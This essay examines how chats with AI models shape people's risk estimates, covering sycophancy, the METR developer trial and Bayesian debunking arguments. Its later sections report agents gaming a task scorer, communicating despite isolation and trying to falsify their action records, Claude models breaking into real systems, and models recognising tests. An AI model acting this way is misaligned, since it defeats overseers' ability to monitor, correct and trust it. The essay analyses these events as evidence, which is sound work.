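A chatbot that receives only text can't watch anyone's head, but the wording of a question can give away a great deal. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022), in *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, examines the conversation that convinced Blake Lemoine that Google's model LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. LaMDA went along with him. It also said that it was afraid of being turned off and that "I am, in fact, a person", according to The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become sentient?*

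Leading questions can also get a model to make other claims about itself. In a mailing-list post, Mazer (2022) mentions an author who gave GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, hints that it was secretly a squirrel, and it went along with them. This report is second-hand and concerns a different model from LaMDA. But if LaMDA would have agreed that it was a squirrel as readily as it agreed that it was sentient, its agreement that it was sentient had a likelihood ratio of about one. Mazer suggested checking this by steering LaMDA towards some other identity and seeing whether it resisted.

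AI researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user "sycophancy". Training can encourage it, because developers adjust chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. Suppose a worried user asks, "Wouldn't a system like you resist being switched off?" and a sceptic asks, "You're just predicting words, aren't you?" The same model may say yes to both, and each of them will come away more confident. Sejnowski warns that "if you have a passionate view, the LLM will deepen your view." (LLM stands for large language model.)

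Sycophancy therefore explains hardened opinions better than it explains reversals. A chatbot that agreed with Hinton's old view of digital computers would not have changed his mind, unless he already had doubts before he asked.

### Two essays in The Economist

In 2022 The Economist published two essays by people who had questioned language models and come to very different conclusions. In *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022), who led an AI team at Google, described telling LaMDA about three children in a playground. Lucy gives Mateo a dandelion, glancing at Ramesh. Mateo squashes it in his fist, and Ramesh looks grimly satisfied. LaMDA's reply was that Lucy might feel slighted, and that Ramesh might be pleased because Lucy was learning that Mateo wasn't always a good playmate. Agüera y Arcas wrote that after such exchanges he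 felt "the ground shift" under his feet.

In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious*, Hofstadter reported questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. When they asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, its answer was 18 hours and 33 minutes. Other answers had the Golden Gate Bridge crossing Egypt for the second time in October 2016 and a violin breaking into four parts when a jelly bean was dropped on it. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" and thought that most people missed this hollowness because they asked easy questions with published answers. He also thought conscious machines were at least decades away, and about a year later he told Kim how terrified he was.

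The two men had tested different models with different kinds of question, so either difference could explain their disagreement. Agüera y Arcas also admitted that LaMDA sometimes made absurd blunders. People disagreed in much the same way even about a single model, GPT-3. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, recalls an email discussion in which Hofstadter, Marcus and others were more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and the blogger Scott Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

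Sejnowski suggested that the models mirrored their questioners. To test this, he first asked GPT-3 two of Hofstadter's questions without any guidance. It again made up answers, giving 10 hours and 33 minutes as the record for walking the Channel and 1978 as the year the bridge was moved. When he added a line saying that the model would reply "Nonsense" to nonsensical questions, GPT-3 called both questions nonsense and still answered correctly that Barcelona had hosted the 1992 Olympics. Sejnowski concluded that Hofstadter's verdict may have reflected his prompts more than GPT-3 itself.

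That is a lot to conclude from three questions, especially since the added line was a warning that nonsense was coming. The forum post *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* gives more examples, in which GPT-3 could answer silly questions with "Yo be real". It gave this reply to a question about an undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa, but also to a sensible one about the size of the house where the American writer Lysander Spooner grew up. The post suggests that GPT-3 had probably seen nothing resembling an answer to the sensible questions it rejected. If so, it could to some extent tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, which is a lesser skill than recognising absurd ones.

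Sejnowski also made the bolder claim that a model appears smarter when its questioner is smarter. He proposed having human raters score the intelligence of interviewers and models, and expected the scores to be highly correlated. Hofstadter's interview doesn't fit this claim well, since he had won a Pulitzer Prize and still got very silly answers. GPT-3 seems to have reflected the kind of question he asked rather than his intelligence. Even a high correlation could arise without models reflecting the interviewer's intelligence, because clever interviewers may ask questions that give a model more chance to show what it can do.

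A model that only mirrored its questioner also couldn't add anything the questioner hadn't supplied. Agüera y Arcas supplied part of LaMDA's insight into Ramesh by asking why Ramesh might be pleased if he had tried to play with Lucy earlier. But when Agüera y Arcas asked what was in Mateo's hand, LaMDA described a crushed yellow flower, though he had never mentioned the colour. A reader can judge the model in any such conversation by crossing out whatever the questioner supplied and looking at what remains.

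### What newer models do with nonsense

Later versions of ChatGPT give sensible answers to Hofstadter's questions, for instance that a jelly bean would bounce off a violin. But he had published the questions with GPT-3's foolish answers, and newer models may have learned from his essay or from the many discussions of it.

A better test uses less famous nonsense. Peter Gostev's *BullshitBench*, a set of such questions, measures whether a model objects to a false premise or answers as if it made sense. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Late that year, Anthropic's Claude models began to object more than 70% of the time. The improvement wasn't universal. When Gostev added OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chat model in May 2026, it clearly rejected 34 of the 100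 questions and partly challenged another 39.

These scores are somewhat rough because the three AI models that assign them agree only about 80% of the time. Still, the scores suggest that someone repeating Hofstadter's experiment in the spring of 2026 could have been impressed or scornful depending on which company's chatbot she used.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

The clearest measurement of how wrong people can be about AI they have used comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The trial included 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly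 assigned each job to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time a job took by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had reduced the time by 20%, but it had increased the time by 19%. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, they would have believed they had finished in 80 minutes when they had taken 119.

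The developers could tell fairly well which jobs would take longer. Their forecasts for individual jobs had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without, where 1 would be perfect. But they got the effect of the AI backwards. A developer does each job only once, with AI or without it, and so never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and spent some of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time feel shorter.

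The trial had so few developers that the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with METR's confidence interval running from 2% to 39%. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving the developers believed in, so the trial is stronger evidence that they misjudged the AI's effect than it is of how much the AI slowed them down.

First-hand use didn't create the error. Becker and colleagues also gave a detailed description of the study to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, who predicted time savings of 39% and 38% and so were further off than the developers. But using the tools did little to correct the developers' estimate. It moved from a 24% saving to a 20% saving, when the tools actually slowed them down by 19%, so they corrected only about 4 of the 43 points by which they were wrong.

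METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI reduced the time per job by 18% for the returning developers (the interval runs from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). So the 2025 slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects experienced programmers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the data suggest "material acceleration", although both intervals include zero effect.

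METR leaned that way because its experiment probably missed the jobs where AI helps most. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back jobs because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20. This still doesn't show that the developers of 2025 had been right about themselves.

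It also doesn't show that people now judge the benefit accurately. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work had become, their median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

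METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR tentatively suggests that the staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected for the error it had revealed. They might also have overcorrected, or AI might help less with their jobs.

The trial measured productivity, not danger, so it would be a mistake to subtract the 39-point gap between what the developers believed and what happened from a risk estimate. But the trial does show that skilled people can use a tool in their own field for many hours and be wrong about whether it helped them.

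### What a chat leaves out

Even a fair judgment of how a model behaves in a chat may not apply to how it behaves elsewhere. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that models can sometimes recognise when someone is testing them, and that this can affect how they behave. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a safe model behaves well in 99% of probing conversations, and that a model which would misuse real access behaves well in 97% of them because the questions look like tests. Good behaviour in one conversation is then only about 1.02 times as likely from the safe model as from the unsafe one. Bad behaviour is ambiguous too, since a model may do things in an obviously staged scenario that it wouldn't do with real users.

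One conversation also can't show whether a model would keep the same aim across many tasks. The stakes in a chat are usually low, so a program's statement that it would never steal is untested if it has had no access to a bank account. A chat also provides almost no evidence about how institutions would respond to a dangerous system, because whether a company would delay a profitable product or a government would step in depends on people who aren't in the conversation.

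So a chat bears mainly on the capability part of a risk estimate. Suppose the woman who started at 5% had reached that figure by multiplying three probabilities: 40% that people will build systems capable of causing a catastrophe, 50% that such systems would then seek power against people's wishes, and 25% that nobody would stop them in time. If her evening with the model raises the first probability to 60%, her estimate rises to 7.5%. Even if she became certain that people will build such systems, her estimate would rise only to 12.5%, so a change in her view of capability alone can't take her to 15%.

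The three figures are connected, however. More capable systems may be harder to stop, and if they arrive sooner, governments will have less time to prepare. She could reasonably raise the 25% for reasons like these, but she would be relying on an argument about institutions that she could also have made after reading the test results.

### Safeguards for the questioner

The simplest safeguard is to write down predictions before opening the chat. Becker and colleagues could compare the developers' expectations with the results because they had asked for forecasts before randomly assigning who would use AI. The woman might write down that she expects the model to solve seven of ten problems, and what she would conclude if it solved four or all ten. If it solves seven, she can still be amazed, but she can see from her note that she has no reason to change her estimate.

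Problems used to test a model's reasoning should be new to it. The Financial Times article *AI has all the answers. Even the wrong ones* describes how the researchers Perez-Cruz and Shin repeatedly gave GPT-4 a well-known logic puzzle. It solved the puzzle every time and explained the logic fluently, in varied ways. When they changed the names of the characters and the months, it gave wrong answers with equally fluent explanations. Its earlier successes were therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than they had seemed.

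Pfungst's main precaution also works for chatbots. If a friend writes the problems and keeps the answers, the woman can ask follow-up questions without steering the model towards a solution she already knows. Someone else should mark the answers without knowing which came from the model and which from people. A chatbot's style may give it away, so it helps to ask for short answers or have someone retype them all in the same plain form.

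Several people should question the model, preferably people with different expectations. The horse Clever Hans responded at least occasionally to forty people, but at first he was dependable only with his owner, von Osten, and one other man, which should have made people suspicious. A person who fears AI and a person who thinks it is hype could each write ten questions and then swap lists. If the model seems brilliant or sinister only when one of them is asking, the cause is probably how that person asks.

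The woman also needs something to compare the model with. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) makes this point about Alan Turing's test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their answers. A questioner who talks to both can compare the machine with a real person instead of with her idea of how people talk. Similarly, the woman could give her ten problems to last year's model. If both models solve eight, the skill that impressed her isn't new, and she has learned nothing that evening about how quickly AI is improving. If the older model solves only two, she has seen real progress. Eight against five would be harder to interpret, because with only ten problems a gap that size could easily be luck.

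## How far to lower an estimate, and to what level

Suppose a woman took none of these precautions, and an alarming chat with an AI model led her to raise her estimate of the risk. A friend then tells her that vivid chats alarm people regardless of what the model can do. How much of that increase she should reverse depends on how often vividness alone would have alarmed her.

### What one alarm is worth

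The numbers in this calculation are invented. Let H be the claim that the model has some dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks without help. Before the chat, the woman's credence in H is 30%. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if H is true and 2% if H is false, so her risk estimate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2%, or 7.4%.

Suppose a chat alarms her with probability 0.8 if the model has the ability and 0.2 if it doesn't. Her alarm then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises her odds on H from 3:7 to 12:7. Her credence in H is now about 63%, and her risk estimate rises to 13.4%.

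Suppose the friend is partly right. Half the time, vividness alone causes alarm, and the other half of the time, alarm depends on the ability as before. The probability of alarm is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9, if H is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6, if it is false. The ratio falls to 1.5 and her risk estimate to 9.0%. If vividness always causes alarm, the ratio is 1 and she should go back to 7.4%.

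| How often vividness alone causes alarm | Likelihood ratio | Credence in H | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 63% | 13.4% |
| 10% of the time | 2.9 | 56% | 12.0% |
| 25% | 2.1 | 48% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 39% | 9.0% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 34% | 8.1% |
| Always | 1 | 30% | 7.4% |

If vividness operates half the time, it removes nearly three quarters of the rise, because it triples the rate of false alarms, from 20% to 60%, but raises the rate of true ones only from 80% to 90%. A critic can therefore justify a large correction without showing that vividness explains everything. But no row of the table falls below 7.4%. A lower estimate would require alarm to be more likely when the model lacks the ability than when it has it.

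The calculation treats her alarm as evidence. If she remembers what the model did, she should use that instead, estimating how probable it would have been with and without the ability. She shouldn't also count her alarm, since it was a reaction to the same events.

### Ten people alarmed at once

The friend's claim that vividness causes alarm "half the time" could mean that each chat has a separate 50% chance of being vivid enough to cause alarm. Or it could mean there is a 50% chance that this model's chats alarm everyone by vividness alone, and otherwise they alarm nobody that way. For one person, both readings give 9.0%.

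When ten people all become alarmed, the right estimate depends heavily on whether their alarms share a cause. If vividness affects each person independently, the ratios multiply, and 1.5 to the power of ten is about 58. Anyone who started where the woman did should now be 96% sure of H and put the risk at 19.3%. But if one shared cause triggers either all ten alarms or none, the probability of ten alarms is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^10, or about 0.55, if H is true, and barely above 0.5 if H is false. The ratio is then only about 1.1, which puts the risk at 7.8%.

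So ten alarms can be weaker evidence than one. Without the shared cause, even a model with the dangerous ability would alarm all ten people only 11% of the time, so their unanimity is mostly evidence that the shared cause was at work. If eight were alarmed and two stayed calm, a cause that alarms everybody could not have operated, and the ratio would rise to 4^6, or 4,096. Real shared causes affect many people but not all, so a figure like that shouldn't be used in practice. Still, some dissent can make the agreement of the others more informative. The calm people also count as evidence against the dangerous ability, and with four alarmed and six calm, the ratio would be 1/16.

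Experts on AI are far from unanimous, as Ng's letter shows, but those who became alarmed in 2023 had tried the same few models within months of each other and listened to one another. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, cites Hinton's May 2023 lecture on digital networks as one source of his own worry. For someone who has already taken that lecture into account, this is some further evidence, because another expert found the lecture convincing, but it isn't a second argument.

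A shared cause of belief change can also be a good reason for it. In November 2026 METR published an investigation of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the investigation led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) A hundred people who change their estimates after reading the same document don't supply a hundred pieces of evidence, so an onlooker would do better to read the document than to count the people who changed their minds. Mowshowitz changed his own estimate only slightly because he had expected the result, and he thinks anyone who changed theirs a lot had probably made an earlier mistake.

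Resignations from AI companies raise the same problem of counting. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* describes those of autumn 2026 as a "preference cascade", with researcher Jacob Coxon's departure as the tipping point. In such a cascade, people who already hold a view in private start to say so once others have. The timing of their announcements then has a shared cause, though they may have formed their views independently. Judging how much the resignations add would require knowing what each person thought before Coxon left. The resignations also don't all concern extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned over the company's safety culture and, according to Mowshowitz, isn't especially worried about existential risk.

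### Whether the starting figure deserves trust

The 7.4% depends on the woman's initial 30% credence in H. The same calculation would give 3.8% if she had started at 10%, and 12.8% if she had started at 60%, which is almost as high as the alarmed estimate the critic wanted to reduce. She and the critic could therefore agree on everything about vividness and still disagree by a factor of three about what her estimate should be. Starting figures can have psychological explanations too, and Carlsmith came to think that his own had been too low.

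Bengio describes his earlier lack of worry in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023). He recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of AI systems whose aims differ from their own. He understood the argument but went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He says most researchers want to believe that they contribute something good and find it painful to think that their work might be very destructive, so they push the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

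A critic of *low* estimates could make the debunking argument about Bengio. His estimate was low, the critic would say, because he wanted to think well of his work. He would have wanted that however dangerous AI was, so the wish doesn't track the danger. If nothing else supported the low estimate, he should have stopped being reassured by it.

But he did have other reasons. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to see them as a threat. He also supposed that human-level AI would probably work quite differently from current methods, which made it hard to design safety measures in advance. Many of his colleagues held the same views, and the researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey expected a similarly long wait. His wish to think well of his work may have stopped him from examining these reasons closely,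 but that doesn't show they were bad at the time.

He changed his estimate because AI advanced sooner than he had expected. By his own account, he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but he grew more impressed over the next month or two. GPT-4 was then clearly better at deliberate reasoning, although he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing and training. He had spent two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He revised his estimate from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He then began reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

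TIME describes Bengio's reaction on encountering ChatGPT as "visceral", which fits the charge that a vivid experience changed his mind better than his own account of a slower change does. The magazine also says he took all winter and much of the spring to adjust. Neither account establishes what changed his mind, since people often misreport this, and someone who has just changed his mind may judge his former self too harshly. In his own essay, Bengio says that his thinking is most likely still biased.

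He also says that on some days he wishes he could brush the thoughts away, and he writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". An alarm that goes against a person's wishes deserves extra weight only if those wishes block a larger share of false alarms than of true ones. If reluctance halves the probability of an alarm both when the danger is real (from 0.8 to 0.4) and when it is not (from 0.2 to 0.1), the ratio is still 4. If the second probability falls to 0.05 instead, because a reluctant person looks harder for mistakes, the ratio rises to 8.

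### Developers and people who expect normality

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants. People who build AI for a living have obvious reasons to want the risk to be low. Their calm can be debunked in the same way as alarm, except that the correction raises the estimate. With the original probabilities, a developer who stays calm after testing the model lowers an onlooker's estimate from 7.4% to 3.7%. If self-interest alone would keep him calm half the time, the onlooker should settle on 6.0%. If it would always keep him calm, she should ignore his calm and return to 7.4%, but his motives never give her a reason to go higher.

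Companies gain from alarm, as Ng argued, but they also gain from reassurance, because few customers want a dangerous product. These incentives are compatible because they affect different parts of a risk estimate. A company has a motive to exaggerate what its model can do and to understate how likely the model is to do harm. Correcting for the exaggeration lowers a risk estimate, and correcting for the understatement raises it.

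The practical way to deal with a suspected motive is to have someone else check the work. METR (2026) did this in May for Anthropic's assessment of the risk from AI that automates AI research, and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR criticized a staff survey for its overly small sample and coarse questions, and identified gaps in the argument, without needing to discuss what Anthropic wanted to be true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published that November, covered the company's next assessment and drew on much more private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

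Someone who expects the next decade to be much like the last would have been right about extinction in every decade so far, so by Klement's standard her method is very reliable. But her record is good because catastrophes are rare. She gives the same answer in dangerous decades and safe ones, so her calm has a likelihood ratio of one and is not evidence that a decade is safe.

She can reply that the rarity is also evidence, because a long run of uneventful decades supports a low starting figure. This is a good reply for dangers that were present all along, such as asteroids. It is weaker for machines that outdo people at planning and research, because no past decade contained any. Bengio similarly says that we have no experience of such machines from which to work out what is safe. She therefore has less evidence than she thought, though this doesn't show that her figure is too low.

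Bengio also responds to people who dismiss the danger as science fiction by pointing out that nuclear power and spaceflight were once science fiction too. The comparison settles little, because time machines were also science fiction and nobody has built one.

### Whether changing sides protects a belief

People who have changed their views sometimes cite the change as a sign of good faith. Hinton held the opposite view for half a century before he came to fear digital intelligence, so nobody can say that he fears it because he always has. *Conversion, Causes, and Closed-Mindedness* (DiPaolo 2020) examines this defence as used by people who reject what their parents taught them. Critics often tell someone, "You just believe that because you were raised to believe it!", and a convert can answer that she was raised to believe the reverse.

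DiPaolo accepts that a certain kind of convert is immune to a debunking charge that is only about where the belief came from. Whether Hinton is that kind of convert depends on what converted him. The defence works against the claim that he absorbed his fear from his training as a scientist, but not against the claim that a vivid chat changed his mind, because that claim is about the conversion itself. The same applies to a sceptic who used to worry about AI and changed her mind after a chatbot gave some foolish answers.

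DiPaolo also thinks that such charges are often really about closed-mindedness, which a conversion may make worse. Psychologists call it "moral self-licensing" when people who have done something good feel entitled to behave less well afterwards. DiPaolo suggests there may be an epistemic version, in which someone who has changed her mind once feels she has proved her openness and stops listening. The evidence he cites concerns moral behaviour, so it is an open question how common this is among people who change their beliefs.

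A convert can guard against this by saying what would change her mind back. Bengio urges AI researchers not to become staunch advocates of one view, and says that being certain of doom is as closed-minded as ridiculing other people's fears. Readers can check whether he follows his own advice by looking at how he responds to good news about safety.

### First cause and present support

Suppose a man dreams that his roof is about to fall in, climbs up to look, and finds a rotten beam. The dream caused his belief that the roof is unsafe, but the beam is now his evidence for it. He therefore has no reason to give up the belief just because dreams don't predict roof failures.

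Suppose the woman with the 13.4% estimate accepts that vividness explains all of her alarm and goes back to 7.4%. Later she reads test results, unconnected with her chat, that are three times as probable if the model has the dangerous ability as if it doesn't. Her credence in H rises from 30% to 56%, and her risk estimate rises to 12.1%, close to the 13.4% she held after the chat. A critic who says "you only believe that because of ChatGPT" would now be wrong about what supports her estimate, though he might still be right that she would never have read the results without the chat.

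So an explanation of what happened in early 2023 also matters less as other evidence comes in. What to believe at the end of 2026 would depend mostly on what people have learned since then, whether or not Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter were right to react as they did.

### Evidence from 2026 that rests on nobody's chat

The fullest account of the attack on Hugging Face comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. OpenAI had been testing its agents on tasks that involved breaking into software, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack,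 mainly to find out how the program that scored their tasks worked, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that this was out of scope. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions.

The agents' messages contain a good deal of apparent excitement, which a reader can ignore without losing anything important. Programs that could not succeed by the permitted route still searched for another one, and hundreds of them divided up the work. This supports the premise that some AI systems will pursue goals. It gives much less support to the idea that they will have a lasting aim, since the agents were trying to pass a test and their activity stopped when the test runs ended. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI also had the right to redact what the investigators wrote.

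Other cases suggest that this was not an isolated event. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic also mentions an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported from its own cyber testing of Claude Mythos 5.

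Anthropic's four incidents are less independent than they look. All of them happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when it was actually online. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of this misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and had later backed away from the letter. The letter's claim was a debunking argument, so the usual test applies to it. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach a real system. It explains why Claude carried on only if a model with good aims would have done the same, which depends on how many signs there were that the system was real.

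There is also evidence on the other side. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That count is useful because incidents of this kind are vivid, and someone who raises her estimate after reading about one is open to the same objection as someone who raises hers after a chat. If a model broke into a real system only once in every 100 million transcripts, a collection of that size would almost certainly contain a case. One alarming story therefore hardly helps distinguish that rate from one a thousand times higher, but the number of cases easily does, since the collection would contain about five at the lower rate and about 4,800 at the higher.

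However, most of those 481 million transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to break into anything. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. That search missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. The larger search used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial scan, so it is not a fully independent check.

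Anthropic's overall verdict was also fairly reassuring. In August 2026 it rated the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers didn't intend) as "low". That was higher than its "very low" rating in February and the "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found in the models of summer 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably contain much of the harm. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

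The rating comes from a company with a motive to find the risk low, which is a reason to look for outside support. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) offers only a little, because it relies entirely on Anthropic's document and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

Even if the rating is correct, it covers only models that existed by mid-July. By November, when Zvi surveyed the news in *AI #195*, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. A 10% estimate for the next decade is mostly about systems that don't exist yet, so it is compatible with a "low" rating for the July models. The rating should lower the estimate of someone who expected those models to be dangerous already.

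The newest evidence on the speed of AI progress suggests more risk. Mowshowitz reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the finding was new information to them and not just a vivid reminder. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers must rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also from METR and dated November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If so, the probabilities in a calculation like the one about H will become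 harder to estimate too.

METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need factual information about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing was titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". A senator who became more worried that day could have been responding to the title or to the testimony. If it was the testimony, he should be able to name a fact in it that he hadn't known and explain why that fact is more likely if AI is dangerous.
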